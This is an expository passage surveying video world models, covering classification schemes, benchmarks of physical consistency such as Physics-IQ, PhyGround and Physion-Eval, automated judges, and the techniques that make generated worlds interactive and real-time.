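Wu, Luo and colleagues assess quality on a separate scale, which grades the evidence for a claim about a system. For an interactive model, the weakest evidence is that its output looks plausible. Stronger evidence is that the predicted changes follow the user's actions, and stronger still is that the state persists and responds correctly to interventions. The strongest evidence is that the predictions lead to better decisions, for instance by helping to train a better robot policy.

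The move from the second of these grades to the third depends on a distinction between smoothness and consistency. A video is temporally coherent if neighbouring frames fit together. It is world-consistent if at least one possible history of the world could have produced all of its frames:

$$\exists\, w_{1:T} \in \mathcal{C},\ \pi_{1:T} \ \text{ such that every frame } \hat{x}_t \text{ is a possible view of } w_t \text{ from camera } \pi_t$$

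In this definition, $w_{1:T}$ is a sequence of world states, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the camera's path, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of histories that obey the assumed rules, such as objects keeping their identity. If a red ball rolls behind the screen and a blue one rolls out at the right moment, the video is smooth, but no permitted history with a single ball explains it. A cut in a film, by contrast, breaks the smoothness without contradicting anything. Researchers can't compute this definition directly because they never have the full set of permitted histories, so they test indirectly by hiding objects, returning to earlier places and intervening.

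*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also classifies tests rather than systems, grouping them under quality, persistence and causality. Quality covers how good short clips look and how well they match the prompt. Persistence covers whether the scene stays consistent over long videos and when the view returns to an earlier place. Causality covers the order of events, physical validity, responses to interventions and usefulness for planning. A typical intervention test generates two videos that are identical until someone pushes an object in one of them. After that, only the object's path should differ.

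Causality is hard to test in text-to-video systems because the prompt can describe the outcome. Wang, Chen and colleagues use the example of a falling apple, where the model may have learned how things fall or may be following a prompt that mentions falling. They call the headings both "levels" and "axes". "Axes" is the better word, since a model with blurry output could still respond correctly to every push. Two of the survey's authors, like two of the roadmap's, work at Kuaishou, but the survey bluntly describes most video generators as "stateless" because they store past frames instead of a compact record of the world.

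### Measuring against ordinary simulators

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from the working simulators that engineers already have, including physics engines such as MuJoCo, game engines such as Unreal and the virtual environments in which programs learn by trial and error. It lists eight capabilities that such software provides. It then labels 200 papers on learned world models, published between 2018 and June 2026, with the one to three capabilities to which each mainly contributes.

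| Capability | What an ordinary simulator provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Exact settings, such as an object's coordinates | 125 | 62.5% |
| Interaction | Any agent can act on any object at any time | 80 | 40% |
| Stability | The same inputs always give the same result | 80 | 40% |
| Evaluation metrics | Scores and correct answers to compare with | 51 | 25.5% |
| Diversity | Varied scenes from changed parameters | 46 | 23% |
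| State feedback | Positions, contacts and rewards on request | 45 | 22.5% |
| Asset construction | Separate objects that a user can edit or replace | 38 | 19% |
| Physics engine | Motion computed from equations | 34 | 17% |

The percentages measure how much attention researchers gave to each capability. A paper on reducing drift counts towards stability however badly its method works, and because each paper gets at most three labels, a paper with physics as its fourth concern doesn't count towards physics. Wang, Deng and colleagues state that the counts don't measure success, but their overview diagram mistakenly marks the three most-studied capabilities as strengths. Stability, for example, is the field's best-known weakness, since they attribute its high count to a consensus that drift is the biggest engineering obstacle to practical use.

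The low count for physics is also weak evidence about how well existing models handle it, because the corpus leaves out plain text-to-video systems. Developers of those systems make some of the strongest claims that their models have learned physics from data.

A second analysis is more informative because it asks what the systems can do. Wang, Deng and colleagues checked the 163 papers that describe a working system for the information each system can return while it runs. They define a rigorous simulator as a function

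$$T: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Pi(\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{F})$$

which takes a state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state together with feedback. Without the feedback, $\mathcal{F}$, this is the ordinary transition rule. They looked for several kinds of feedback and recorded doubtful cases separately. Of the 163 systems, 65 report something about the agent itself, such as the camera's position or a robot's joint angles. Another 45 return sensor-like output beyond ordinary video, such as depth, and 20 return a reward or a signal that the task is over. Only 6, or about 4%, let a user query the state of other named things in the scene or its physical parameters.

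The ball behind the screen shows why the last figure matters. A system that returns a depth map gives the distance to the screen, because a camera can't see the ball behind it. A system with queryable states would return the ball's distance past the screen's edge and its speed, $(x, v)$, even while the ball is hidden. A robot needs both numbers to catch the ball, and a researcher needs them to check whether the simulation is right.

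OrbiSim, one of the six, separates in practice the two functions that Yue and colleagues could separate only in theory. One module computes the positions and velocities of objects in an explicit list, and a diffusion model turns the list into pictures. Anyone can read the list, and correct motion doesn't depend on the diffusion model. But the physics module can simulate only phenomena whose equations someone has written down. Another of the six, VectorWorld, produces a map of lanes and road users instead of video.

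The other 157 systems lack an interface, but they may still have a state. A network might track the hidden ball in its intermediate computations without offering any way to query it. V-JEPA 2-AC can plan a robot's movements with features that no person can read. Wang, Deng and colleagues accept this as effective feedback, but object that a human operator could not check such features when safety depends on them.

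They conclude that learned models can already stand in for ordinary simulators under restricted conditions but remain "a critical step" short of being simulators in the strict sense. Part of the gap is simply that few papers report whether the same inputs and random seed reproduce the same rollout. Without that information, an engineer can't tell whether a changed result comes from a changed model or from chance.

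### Five systems in six schemes

The table below places five systems in each scheme. A dagger (†) marks a placement inferred from the scheme's definitions or from a closely related system. The other placements come from the schemes' authors. Wang, Chen and colleagues sort tests rather than systems, so their row shows which tests could apply to each system.

| Scheme | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | GameNGen | Genie 3 | V-JEPA 2 |
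|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Generation 2 | Generation 2 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Before Stage III† | Before Stage III† | Stage III | Stage III | Stage I† |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Level 1 or 2† | Level 1 or 2† | Level 5 | Level 5† | No level† |
| Wu, Luo and colleagues | Frames, no actions† | Frames, no actions† | Frames, new actions during rollout | Frames, new actions during rollout | Features, all three kinds of control |
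| Wang, Chen and colleagues | All tests, intervening only at the start† | All tests, intervening only at the start† | All tests, intervening at any frame† | All tests, intervening at any frame† | Causality, through planning† |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | Not counted† | Not counted† | Interaction | Not counted | Controllability |

Sora 2 and Veo 3 are at Level 1 when the user gives only a prompt and at Level 2 when the user adds a picture. Genie 3 is at Level 5 by analogy with Genie 2. V-JEPA 2 has no level because it makes no images, but it falls in Stage I because Bai and colleagues put other networks that learn from masked video there. Wang, Deng and colleagues leave Genie 3 out of their statistics because Google DeepMind described it in a blog post, not a paper. In the fourth row, V-JEPA 2 includes the robot version.

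Sora 2 and Veo 3 appear together in every row. Yue and colleagues rank GameNGen level with Sora 2, marking it down for weak planning and physics. Wu, Yang and colleagues focus on how it responds to actions and use it to illustrate their top level. Both descriptions can be accurate because the two teams are grading different things.

Agreement between schemes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share authors. Ming-Hsuan Yang co-wrote the five-stage ladder and the two-axis survey, and Ziwei Liu co-wrote the two-axis survey and the five-level ladder.

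### What a ladder assumes

A ladder assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order. If a scheme tracks $k$ abilities, each either present or absent, systems could show $2^k$ combinations, but a ladder that adds one ability per rung can represent only $k+1$ of them. With three abilities, that is 4 combinations out of 8. With the eight capabilities of an ordinary simulator, it is 9 out of 256. Psychologists similarly call a set of test questions a Guttman scale when anyone who passes a hard question also passes all the easier ones.

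Sora 2 and GameNGen show that video models don't form a scale on which each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. Sora 2 can produce many kinds of scene but doesn't accept actions partway through. GameNGen accepts an action at every frame but produces only *Doom*. Whichever ability is treated as the lower level, one of the two systems has the higher ability without it. Genie 3 has both abilities, so it ranks above the other two on these criteria, but neither Sora 2 nor GameNGen ranks above the other. Separate axes can leave them unranked, but a ladder has to order them, usually by giving one ability more weight without stating how much more.

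The control axis in Wu, Luo and colleagues' grid has an order, because a model that accepts new actions during a rollout can also follow a list of actions fixed in advance. The other axis has no such order, because predicting features is neither an earlier nor a later stage than predicting frames.

Numbering the levels can also mislead, because the evidence that work on the lower ones brings the higher ones closer is mixed at best. Wang, Deng and colleagues cite World-in-World, a benchmark in which an agent uses a model's predictions to carry out tasks. Better-looking video did not guarantee more success on those tasks, and how accurately the model responded to actions mattered more. A company that spent its budget on sharper clips could therefore advance on a scale that begins with visual quality without making its model much more useful for robots.

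Finally, each ladder leads to a single goal, and the goals differ. Bai and colleagues want a world that continues without its user, Yue and colleagues want one that gets the probabilities of real events right, and Wu, Yang and colleagues want one in which actions have the right consequences. Comparing models along axes avoids choosing one goal, but the choice of axes is still a judgement about what matters. The eight-capability yardstick uses a conventional simulator as the goal, so a model scores lower for lacking editable objects even if it is only meant to help a robot plan.

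The scale for evidence that Wu, Luo and colleagues propose seems the best use of a ranking, because it ranks claims and leaves the systems to be described along separate axes. But meeting a higher grade doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. A robot that looks again and replans after every movement can succeed with a poor world model, because each new look corrects the last bad prediction. Wu, Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the model's predictions separately from the robot's success rate.

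## How is physical consistency measured, and how do current models score?

Researchers use three standards to check a video model's predictions directly. A video has visual realism if it looks like real footage. It has physical plausibility if people, or a model used in their place, detect no violation of physics in it. It has physical accuracy if quantities measured in it agree with the physical law or real event they should follow.

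Today's leading models do well on realism but much worse on plausibility. Trained annotators find errors in most of the videos these models make of physical events. On accuracy, the best model in a recent test scored about 51 out of 100, though the score depends heavily on how much error the scoring rules tolerate.

### A falling ball by three standards

If air resistance is negligible, a ball dropped from rest falls $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. It falls about 0.31 metres in the first quarter of a second, 0.92 in the next and 1.53 in the one after that. These distances are in the ratio 1:3:5 because the total distance grows with the square of the time (1, 4, 9), and each interval adds the difference between one square and the next.

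Suppose a generated clip instead shows the ball falling at a constant speed. The clip may be visually realistic, with flawless lighting and texture. Many viewers would also find it plausible, since the ball goes down as expected and the fall lasts less than a second. But the distances now have the ratio 1:1:1, so the clip is inaccurate.

The ratio can be checked without knowing the video's scale. A ball that falls 40, 120 and 200 pixels in three equal intervals passes, and so does the same ball filmed from twice as far away, which falls 20, 60 and 100 pixels. Uniform slow motion doesn't affect the result either. But $g$ also cancels out, so the check tests the form of the law and not the value of its constant, and a ball falling under the Moon's gravity would pass too. The check also requires a side view, because perspective distorts distances towards or away from the camera.

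### Asking people what looks wrong

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses human annotation to test whether generated videos are plausible. The researchers collected 2,486 real clips that each show a clear physical process, such as melting or pouring. Most are third-person views, and the rest are first-person footage of people working in kitchens. The researchers gave the opening frame and a caption of each clip to Alibaba's open model Wan 2.2 and four commercial systems, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast.

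Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees looked for physical errors. Two of them examined each video independently, marking when each error occurred to a tenth of a second, what kind it was and why it was wrong. A senior annotator settled disagreements. They found at least one error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Kling 2.5 did best in third person, with errors in 73.8% of its videos, but its first-person rate was 96.4%. Wan 2.2's rate fell from 90.3% in third person to 83.5% in first person, the lowest first-person rate of any model. Objects in first-person videos often vanished or changed identity, which is a problem for robotics because a robot's camera sees the world from a similar viewpoint.

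These rates are high partly because the researchers chose scenes in which physics is prominent and failed a video for even one small error. The experts annotated only generated videos, so nobody knows how often they would have flagged real footage.

Zhang and colleagues' second study does include real footage. Sixteen untrained viewers judged a mixture of real clips and generated clips that the researchers had already screened for clear errors. The measure was the difference between two acceptance rates:

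$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G$$

$J$ is the gap between $\pi_R$, the share of real clips that viewers accepted as physically realistic, and $\pi_G$, the share of generated clips they accepted. Depending on the model, $J$ ranged from 24.9 to 37.1 percentage points for third-person videos and from 48.4 to 61.8 for first-person videos. Zhang and colleagues call this reliable detection, which is generous for the third-person videos. If viewers accepted 90% of the real clips, a gap of 37 points would mean that they also accepted 53% of the generated clips, which had known errors.

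Fatigue can also distort such judgements, because a tired annotator may give every video the same score or miss subtle errors. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) report in *PhyGround* that 12 annotators each labelled about 1,700 videos for an earlier benchmark, VideoPhy-2. For PhyGround they recruited 459 people, who rated about 12.6 videos each. They trained everyone on examples first, randomized the order and hid the names of the models. They then discarded annotators whose answers looked careless, such as those who had copied one score across all the questions, which left 352.

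To test whether the remaining ratings were stable, Lin and colleagues repeatedly split the annotators into two halves and ranked the models separately with each. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.93. Dropping a random 30% of the annotators shifted the models' scores by 0.03 points on the five-point scale, but using only 20 annotators shifted them by about 0.2, so a small panel could easily reorder models with similar scores.

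PhyGround covers 13 physical laws across solid bodies, fluids and optics. Annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 on the two to four laws that applied to it, and also on general qualities such as whether objects persisted. Wan 2.2's larger version and Veo 3.1 tied for first among eight models, with 3.28 overall. Because the scale starts at 1, 3.28 is 57% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, though Lin and colleagues treat a score of 3.3 as 66%.

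The two tied models had different strengths. Veo 3.1 was better at fluids (3.65 against 3.18), and Wan 2.2 was slightly better at solid bodies (3.23 against 3.12). Across all eight models, solid bodies were the hardest domain, averaging 2.79, while optics averaged 3.24. Simple collisions and falls are apparently harder to generate convincingly than shadows and reflections.

### Comparing with a filmed continuation

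Annotators can say that a video looks wrong without knowing what should have happened. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of real footage covering 66 scenarios, such as a falling row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The team staged each scenario twice and filmed it from three fixed camera positions, which gave 396 eight-second videos.

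The test works as follows:

1. The researchers cut each video after three seconds, at a moment when the event has started but its outcome is still open. The first domino has tipped, for example, but has not touched the second.
2. A model receives the opening and generates the next five seconds. Some models can take several frames, while others, including Sora, take only the last one. Most also get a caption that describes the scene without giving away the outcome.
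3. A program marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next, in both the real and the generated continuation. This produces a map of where and when things move.
4. Four metrics compare the two continuations. Spatial overlap checks where movement happens. Spatiotemporal overlap checks where and when it happens, and weighted overlap checks where and how much. The fourth metric is the average squared difference between the pixels themselves.
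5. The researchers compare the two real takes with each other in the same way. Even real experiments don't repeat exactly, so this sets the level that a perfect model could be expected to reach.

For the overlap metrics, the program divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. Let $v$ be a metric's average when comparing the generated videos with the first take, and $r$ its average when comparing the second take with the first. The score is then

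$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{v_{\text{space}}}{r_{\text{space}}} + \frac{v_{\text{time}}}{r_{\text{time}}} + \frac{v_{\text{weight}}}{r_{\text{weight}}}\right) - \left(v_{\text{pixel}} - r_{\text{pixel}}\right)$$

multiplied by 100, so a second real take would score 100.

The best of the eight model versions scored 29.5. Across the models, physics scores were largely uncorrelated with visual realism. This is the benchmark's best-known result, and it counts against inferring physical understanding from realistic footage. The two could still be related, because eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. The models tested were also early ones, such as the first Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Stable Video Diffusion.

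Part of the shortfall comes from giving some models only one frame, which doesn't show how fast things are moving. Motamed and colleagues therefore expected models that take several frames to have an advantage.

### What the audit changed

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself in *Physics-IQ Verified*, with advice from two of its original researchers. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, and the caption did not say how fast. One model made the ball stop short, which is physically possible but counted as wrong. The new prompt says the ball hits the duck. The team also described the fixed camera more fully and added an instruction to introduce nothing new. With an old prompt, one model had made a hand appear and interfere with a rubber duck that was meant to sit still.

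In 59 videos, the movement maps included things unrelated to the experiment, such as the mechanical grabber that released a falling object. The team froze those parts of the image so that they no longer counted as movement. Finally, they calculated the score separately for each video, capped each metric at the level of a second real take, and weighted all four metrics equally. The pixel metric had hardly mattered in the original formula, taking only 0.3 points off the highest score reported on the original benchmark, 62.6, which came from a method that used a model like V-JEPA 2 to guide a video generator.

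Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer models on both versions, giving each a single starting frame:

| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The formulas differ, so the models' ranking is more informative than the change in any one score. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Changing the formula alone did not alter the ranking, so these shifts came from the prompts and the clean-up. Wan 2.2 lost the most from the clean-up, which suggests that part of its lead came from reproducing irrelevant movement.

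Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release. With the same prompts, it scored 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. An unsteady camera probably explains part of the drop. The pixel differences rose roughly eightfold, and the audit's rewritten prompts, which greatly reduced unwanted camera movement, doubled the April score. A moving camera changes almost every pixel, so a video can fail this benchmark even if every object in it moves correctly. The drop also means that a commercial model's score applies only to the date of the test.

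The audit kept the overlap metrics, which can give a high score to a physically wrong video. Suppose the duck stops the dominoes halfway along the row in the real video, but the whole row falls in the generated one. The generated movement covers twice the correct area, so the spatial overlap is 50%. Two real takes overlap by about 66% on this metric, so the generated video gets about three-quarters of full marks even though it gets the outcome being tested wrong. The spatiotemporal metric is stricter because there is no overlap in the frames where only the generated dominoes are still falling.

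### Measuring quantities in the video

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests physical accuracy without reference footage. Each of its 40 tasks is a small experiment in which a physical law predicts a relationship that can be measured on screen. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing, whatever its speed. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in time even if one is heavier. The tasks also cover optics, fluids, melting, magnetism, sand and soap bubbles.

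An image generator draws the starting frame, and the video model continues from it according to a prompt. Software then tracks the objects and measures positions, angles or timings. Most measurements convert an error $e$ into a score with

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

where $a$ is the size of error that earns half marks. For free fall, one of two measurements is the 1:3:5 test. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances in three equal intervals, the error is

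$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{d_2}{3d_1} - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_3}{5d_1} - 1\right)^2\right]}$$

and $a$ is 0.10. Distances of 40, 120 and 200 pixels give an error of zero and a score of 100%. Distances of 40, 100 and 150 pixels, in which the ball clearly speeds up but not by enough, give an error of 0.21 and a score of 32%. A ball falling at constant speed gets 12%.

The test is very sensitive to errors in finding the moment of release. With quarter-second intervals at 24 frames a second, starting one frame late would turn a perfect 1:3:5 into 1:2.5:4 and cut the score to 35%. A late start does not affect the second free-fall measurement, which checks whether the ball gains speed at a steady rate. Gao and colleagues also ran their software on 480 simple animations that obey the laws, which scored an average of 97.5 out of 100. The measurements therefore work on clean images,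 but generated videos are messier and harder to track.

A separate model, Qwen3.6-27B, first scores each video on whether it is coherent over time and shows what the experiment needs. This coherence score makes up 15% of the overall score and the physics score makes up 85%, but the physics score counts only if coherence is at least 80. The table gives averages over all 40 tasks, with four videos per task from each model.

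| Model | Coherence | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 98.25 | 51.11 | 57.76 |
| MiniMax H3 | 91.06 | 49.12 | 54.89 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 90.07 | 35.44 | 42.46 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 69.44 | 37.52 | 37.79 |
| Wan 2.2 | 75.91 | 33.11 | 35.66 |
| LingBot-Video | 77.66 | 25.84 | 32.25 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 75.16 | 28.25 | 31.97 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 50.00 | 17.81 | 18.81 |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scores almost perfectly on coherence but gets only about half marks for physics. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little by itself. The free-fall videos are clearer evidence, because all of them passed the coherence check but their average physics score was 13.9, close to what a ball falling at constant speed would get. The ball moved downward and its appearance stayed consistent, but its motion did not follow the law of free fall.

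Results on the other tasks varied widely. In one of the hardest, a block of ice with a stone inside floats in water and melts. The water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks. All eight models scored zero for physics, though a zero can also mean that the software could not measure the change. Every model scored above 93 overall on a task in which liquid settles to the same level in two connected tubes.

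Gao and colleagues suggest that models find such stable arrangements easier. Another possible explanation is the scoring rules, whose tolerance $a$ differs greatly between tasks. For the connected tubes it is 1.0, so an obvious difference in level, a tenth of the frame's height, still earns 91% on the main measurement. Water should expand by about 9% when it freezes, but a video in which it does not expand at all would score about 96 for physics. Six of the eight models scored between 88 and 96 on that task, so these scores don't show that they reproduced the expansion. Seedance 2.5's overall score of 57.76 is useful for ranking it against other models on this test, but it does not mean that the model gets 58% of physics right.

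Wan 2.2 appears in all four benchmarks, though not always in the same configuration. It tied for first of eight models in PhyGround, came third of six in Physics-IQ Verified, and came fifth of eight in Gao and colleagues' benchmark. In Physion-Eval, it came fourth of five for third-person video and first for first-person video. The benchmarks compare different sets of models and test different abilities, so a developer could cite whichever result looks best. All four fix the model's input before the video starts, so they can't test how a model responds to a user's actions. That requires separate benchmarks for interactive worlds.

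### Automated judges

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to judge videos. Motamed and colleagues write in the 2026 conference version of their paper that they rejected this approach for Physics-IQ because such models were not sensitive enough to violations of physics.

Physion-Eval supports that decision. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the third-person videos with clear errors and 90.1% of the first-person ones. The best of ten automated judges scored a $J$ of 19.1 points on third-person videos and 9.8 on first-person videos, well below untrained viewers. In one video, a melting block of ice sprayed water for no reason and grew larger, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only a shadow error that was not there.

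AI judges can also be too harsh. In PhyGround, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the reflection of a rotating teapot in a mirror 1 out of 5, while people gave it 4.7. On the fluid videos, Gemini's average was 1.86, compared with 3.57 for people. When the prompt listed specific things to look for under each law, Gemini's average rose to 3.29, much closer to the human score.

Lin and colleagues responded by training a smaller judge, PhyJudge-9B, on their human ratings. On videos from Veo 3.1, which they had left out of the training, its average scores differed from people's by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone can download the judge, so its behaviour will not change without warning, as a commercial model's might. But the 3.3% is a difference between averages, so errors on individual videos can cancel out. If people rated two videos 2 and 4, and a judge rated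 them 4 and 2, the difference would be zero. The figure is good evidence that PhyJudge-9B can compare whole models, but weaker evidence that it can find the error in a particular clip.

Gao and colleagues use Qwen only to decide whether a video is coherent enough to count, and they calculate the physics score from measurements. They compared this system with human ratings on 917 pairs of videos, counting agreement when both ranked a pair the same way or both called it a tie. The system agreed with a human annotator on 51.6% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for a vision-language model that judged the physics directly and 56.6% for a second human annotator. Few people could tell by eye whether distances have the ratio 1:3:5, so some of the system's disagreements with people may be human errors.

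### More than one right answer

Comparing a generated video with filmed footage treats the filmed outcome as the only correct one, although an experiment may have several valid outcomes, as with the tennis ball that stopped short of the duck. Rädsch and colleagues reduced the problem by writing more specific prompts but acknowledge that their version may still penalize a plausible video that differs from the recording.

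PhyGround avoids the problem by stating the outcome in the prompt. For example, it changed "A ball rolls across a table" so that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Annotators then know what to look for, and a model cannot pass by showing the ball stop. But the model no longer has to predict what happens. A good score shows that it can depict a fall described in the prompt, whereas Physics-IQ tests whether it can predict one.

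Testing whether a video obeys a physical relationship, as Gao and colleagues do, is the most satisfying method where it applies. For example, an object can be thrown at any speed as long as its height is a quarter of the distance it travels. But few everyday events reduce to a ratio, and no such rule describes how a dropped glass should shatter. A video can also satisfy the rule and still be wrong in every respect the software doesn't measure.

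None of these methods checks whether outcomes occur at the right frequency, as Generation 4 requires. Physics-IQ has two real takes of each experiment, which give a rough idea of how much outcomes vary but not how likely each one is. PhyGround uses one video per model and prompt, and Gao and colleagues average the scores of four. A model could therefore do well on all three even if it made every dropped cup break.

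## What makes a generated world interactive?

A generated world is interactive if a user can change what happens next while it is running. Liu and colleagues also require the world to respond immediately. Models like Sora generate all the frames of a clip together, so a user can't change the clip partway through or get an immediate response.

Engineers make a video generation model interactive by feeding actions into the network, restricting it to past frames, reducing the number of denoising steps, and training it on its own output. The best systems now run at 24 frames a second and follow movement commands fairly well. It is much less clear whether they respond correctly when a user acts on an object, partly because few benchmarks test this.

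### Feeding in the action

A key press is a single choice, while the latent for one frame contains thousands of numbers. The simplest method Liu and colleagues describe turns the action into a short list of numbers and attaches it to the video patches, so that the transformer can use it like any other patch. Another method rescales the network's intermediate features:

$$f' = \gamma(a) \odot f + \beta(a)$$

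A small network uses the action $a$ to compute the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ applied to the features $f$. Text usually enters through cross-attention, which lets each patch draw on the relevant words. Some systems instead rebuild the scene in 3D, render it from the new camera position and have the network complete the image. Like a depth map, the rendered image determines much of the layout before the network starts.

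A network can learn to ignore the action, because past frames alone predict the next one quite well. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its second Genie model, report using classifier-free guidance to improve control. The system predicts the clean latent twice, once with the action ($\hat z_a$) and once without it ($\hat z_\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

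$$\hat z = \hat z_\varnothing + w\,(\hat z_a - \hat z_\varnothing)$$

A weight $w$ above 1 increases the action's influence but requires a second network pass at every denoising step. Liu and colleagues also warn that following each new action closely makes it harder to stay consistent with earlier frames.

### Actions without labels

These methods need training video with a record of the actions. For GameNGen, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, first trained a software agent to play *Doom* and saved its sessions. Most internet video has no such record. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way for the first Genie model to infer the actions from the footage:

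1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and describes the change with one of eight codes, called latent actions.
2. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to reconstruct the next frame.
3. Training reduces the decoder's error. The code is the only route by which information about the next frame can reach the decoder, so the encoder learns to use it for the most important change.
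4. A separate dynamics model learns to predict the next frame from past frames and codes.
5. For play, the researchers discard the encoder and decoder and keep the eight codes. The user picks a number from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model generates the next frame.

A choice among eight codes carries three bits of information, while a frame of 160 by 90 pixels in full colour takes about 346,000 bits before compression. A code can therefore only indicate which of eight broad kinds of change is happening, not describe the next frame. Bruce and colleagues trained their model on 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, where the character's running and jumping accounts for much of the change on screen. Players have to find out what each code does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller, but each code's effect stayed the same from scene to scene.

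Nothing in the training forces a code to represent the player's choice. If an enemy's jumps were more useful for predicting the next frame, a code could come to stand for those. Bruce and colleagues measured control by generating video with the inferred codes and again with random ones:

$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}_t) - \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}'_t)$$

PSNR measures how closely two images match, pixel by pixel. Here $x_t$ is the real frame, $\hat{x}_t$ is the frame generated from inferred codes, and $\hat{x}'_t$ is the frame generated from random codes. A result of zero would mean that the codes had no effect. A large result shows that the codes steer the video, but not that they match the buttons the original player pressed.

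The same method works outside games. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate model on robot videos without using the recorded commands, and it also learned consistent latent actions.

### The time budget

Once the network takes actions as input, it can no longer use future frames. A causal mask, like those in language models, stops each patch from drawing on later frames. Genie 2 used such a mask in training. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) explains that Runway built its world model by adapting one that used both past and future frames, then training it further until it generated from the past alone. The resulting model has no fixed clip length.

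The model also has to be fast. At 24 frames a second, it has 41.7 milliseconds to generate each frame. Many systems generate several frames as one block, which allows 167 milliseconds for a block of four. If the sampler needs 50 network passes per block, each pass has to finish in 3.3 milliseconds, far too little time for a network with billions of parameters. With four passes, each can take 42 milliseconds. Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of passes and cuts this to 21 milliseconds, unless engineers train its effect into the network.

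Blocks make generation easier for the network but slow the controls, because the system reads the user's input only once per block. Suppose a block takes the full 167 milliseconds to compute. A key pressed just before the computation starts affects the picture 167 milliseconds later, but one pressed just after must wait for the next block and takes 333 milliseconds, so the average delay is 250 milliseconds. A system that made one frame at a time would average about 63 milliseconds, but it would have to finish each of its four passes in 10 milliseconds.

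Few openly available models meet the budget on a single graphics processor. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for interactive models, lists how long ten of them took to make one second of video on an Nvidia A100. Matrix-Game 3.0 took half a second and was the only one faster than real time. Matrix-Game 2.0, which its own paper describes as real-time, took 5.6 seconds, so the figures depend on hardware and settings. LingBot-World took about four and a half minutes and Fantasy-World about 39 minutes. These figures measure how fast a model produces video, not how soon it responds to a user. A system that made ten seconds of video in five seconds would be faster than real time, but a user could still wait five seconds for a key press to take effect.

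### Cutting fifty steps to four

Engineers reduce the number of steps by distillation, in which a fast student network learns from a slow teacher. A student that learned to make one best guess would produce blurry videos. Distribution matching distillation avoids this by comparing the student's videos with real ones as a group.

The student makes a video in a few steps, and a program adds noise to it. Two networks then estimate the clean version. One is the teacher, which has learned what real video looks like. The other is a helper that trains continuously on the student's output, so it has learned what the student's videos look like. The difference between their estimates is the correction:

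$$\Delta \hat{x} \propto D_{\text{teacher}}(\hat{x}_\tau) - D_{\text{helper}}(\hat{x}_\tau)$$

Here $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the student's video with noise added, and each $D$ is a network's estimate of the clean version. If the student tends to make grass too grey, the teacher's estimate is greener than the helper's, and the correction pushes the student towards green. When the two estimates agree, the student's videos have the same statistics as the teacher's and the correction is zero.

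CausVid, a method from 2025, distills a teacher model that uses the whole clip into a student model that uses only past frames. The student needs about four denoising steps, compared with the teacher's 50.

Running in real time can reduce quality. The sample videos in the Genie 2 announcement come from the slow, undistilled model, and Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled version, which people can play in real time, looks worse.

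### Training on the model's own frames

During play, a frame-by-frame model generates each new frame from frames it generated earlier. Teacher forcing, the standard training method, gives it real past frames instead, so it isn't trained to recover from its own errors, such as a slightly wrong wall colour.

Diffusion Forcing gives each training frame its own noise level, so the model learns to continue from noisy frames as well as clean ones. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), this only partly prepares the model to continue from its own output, because the noisy frames still come from real footage. Random noise is not much like the mistakes a video model makes, such as moving a door slightly to the left.

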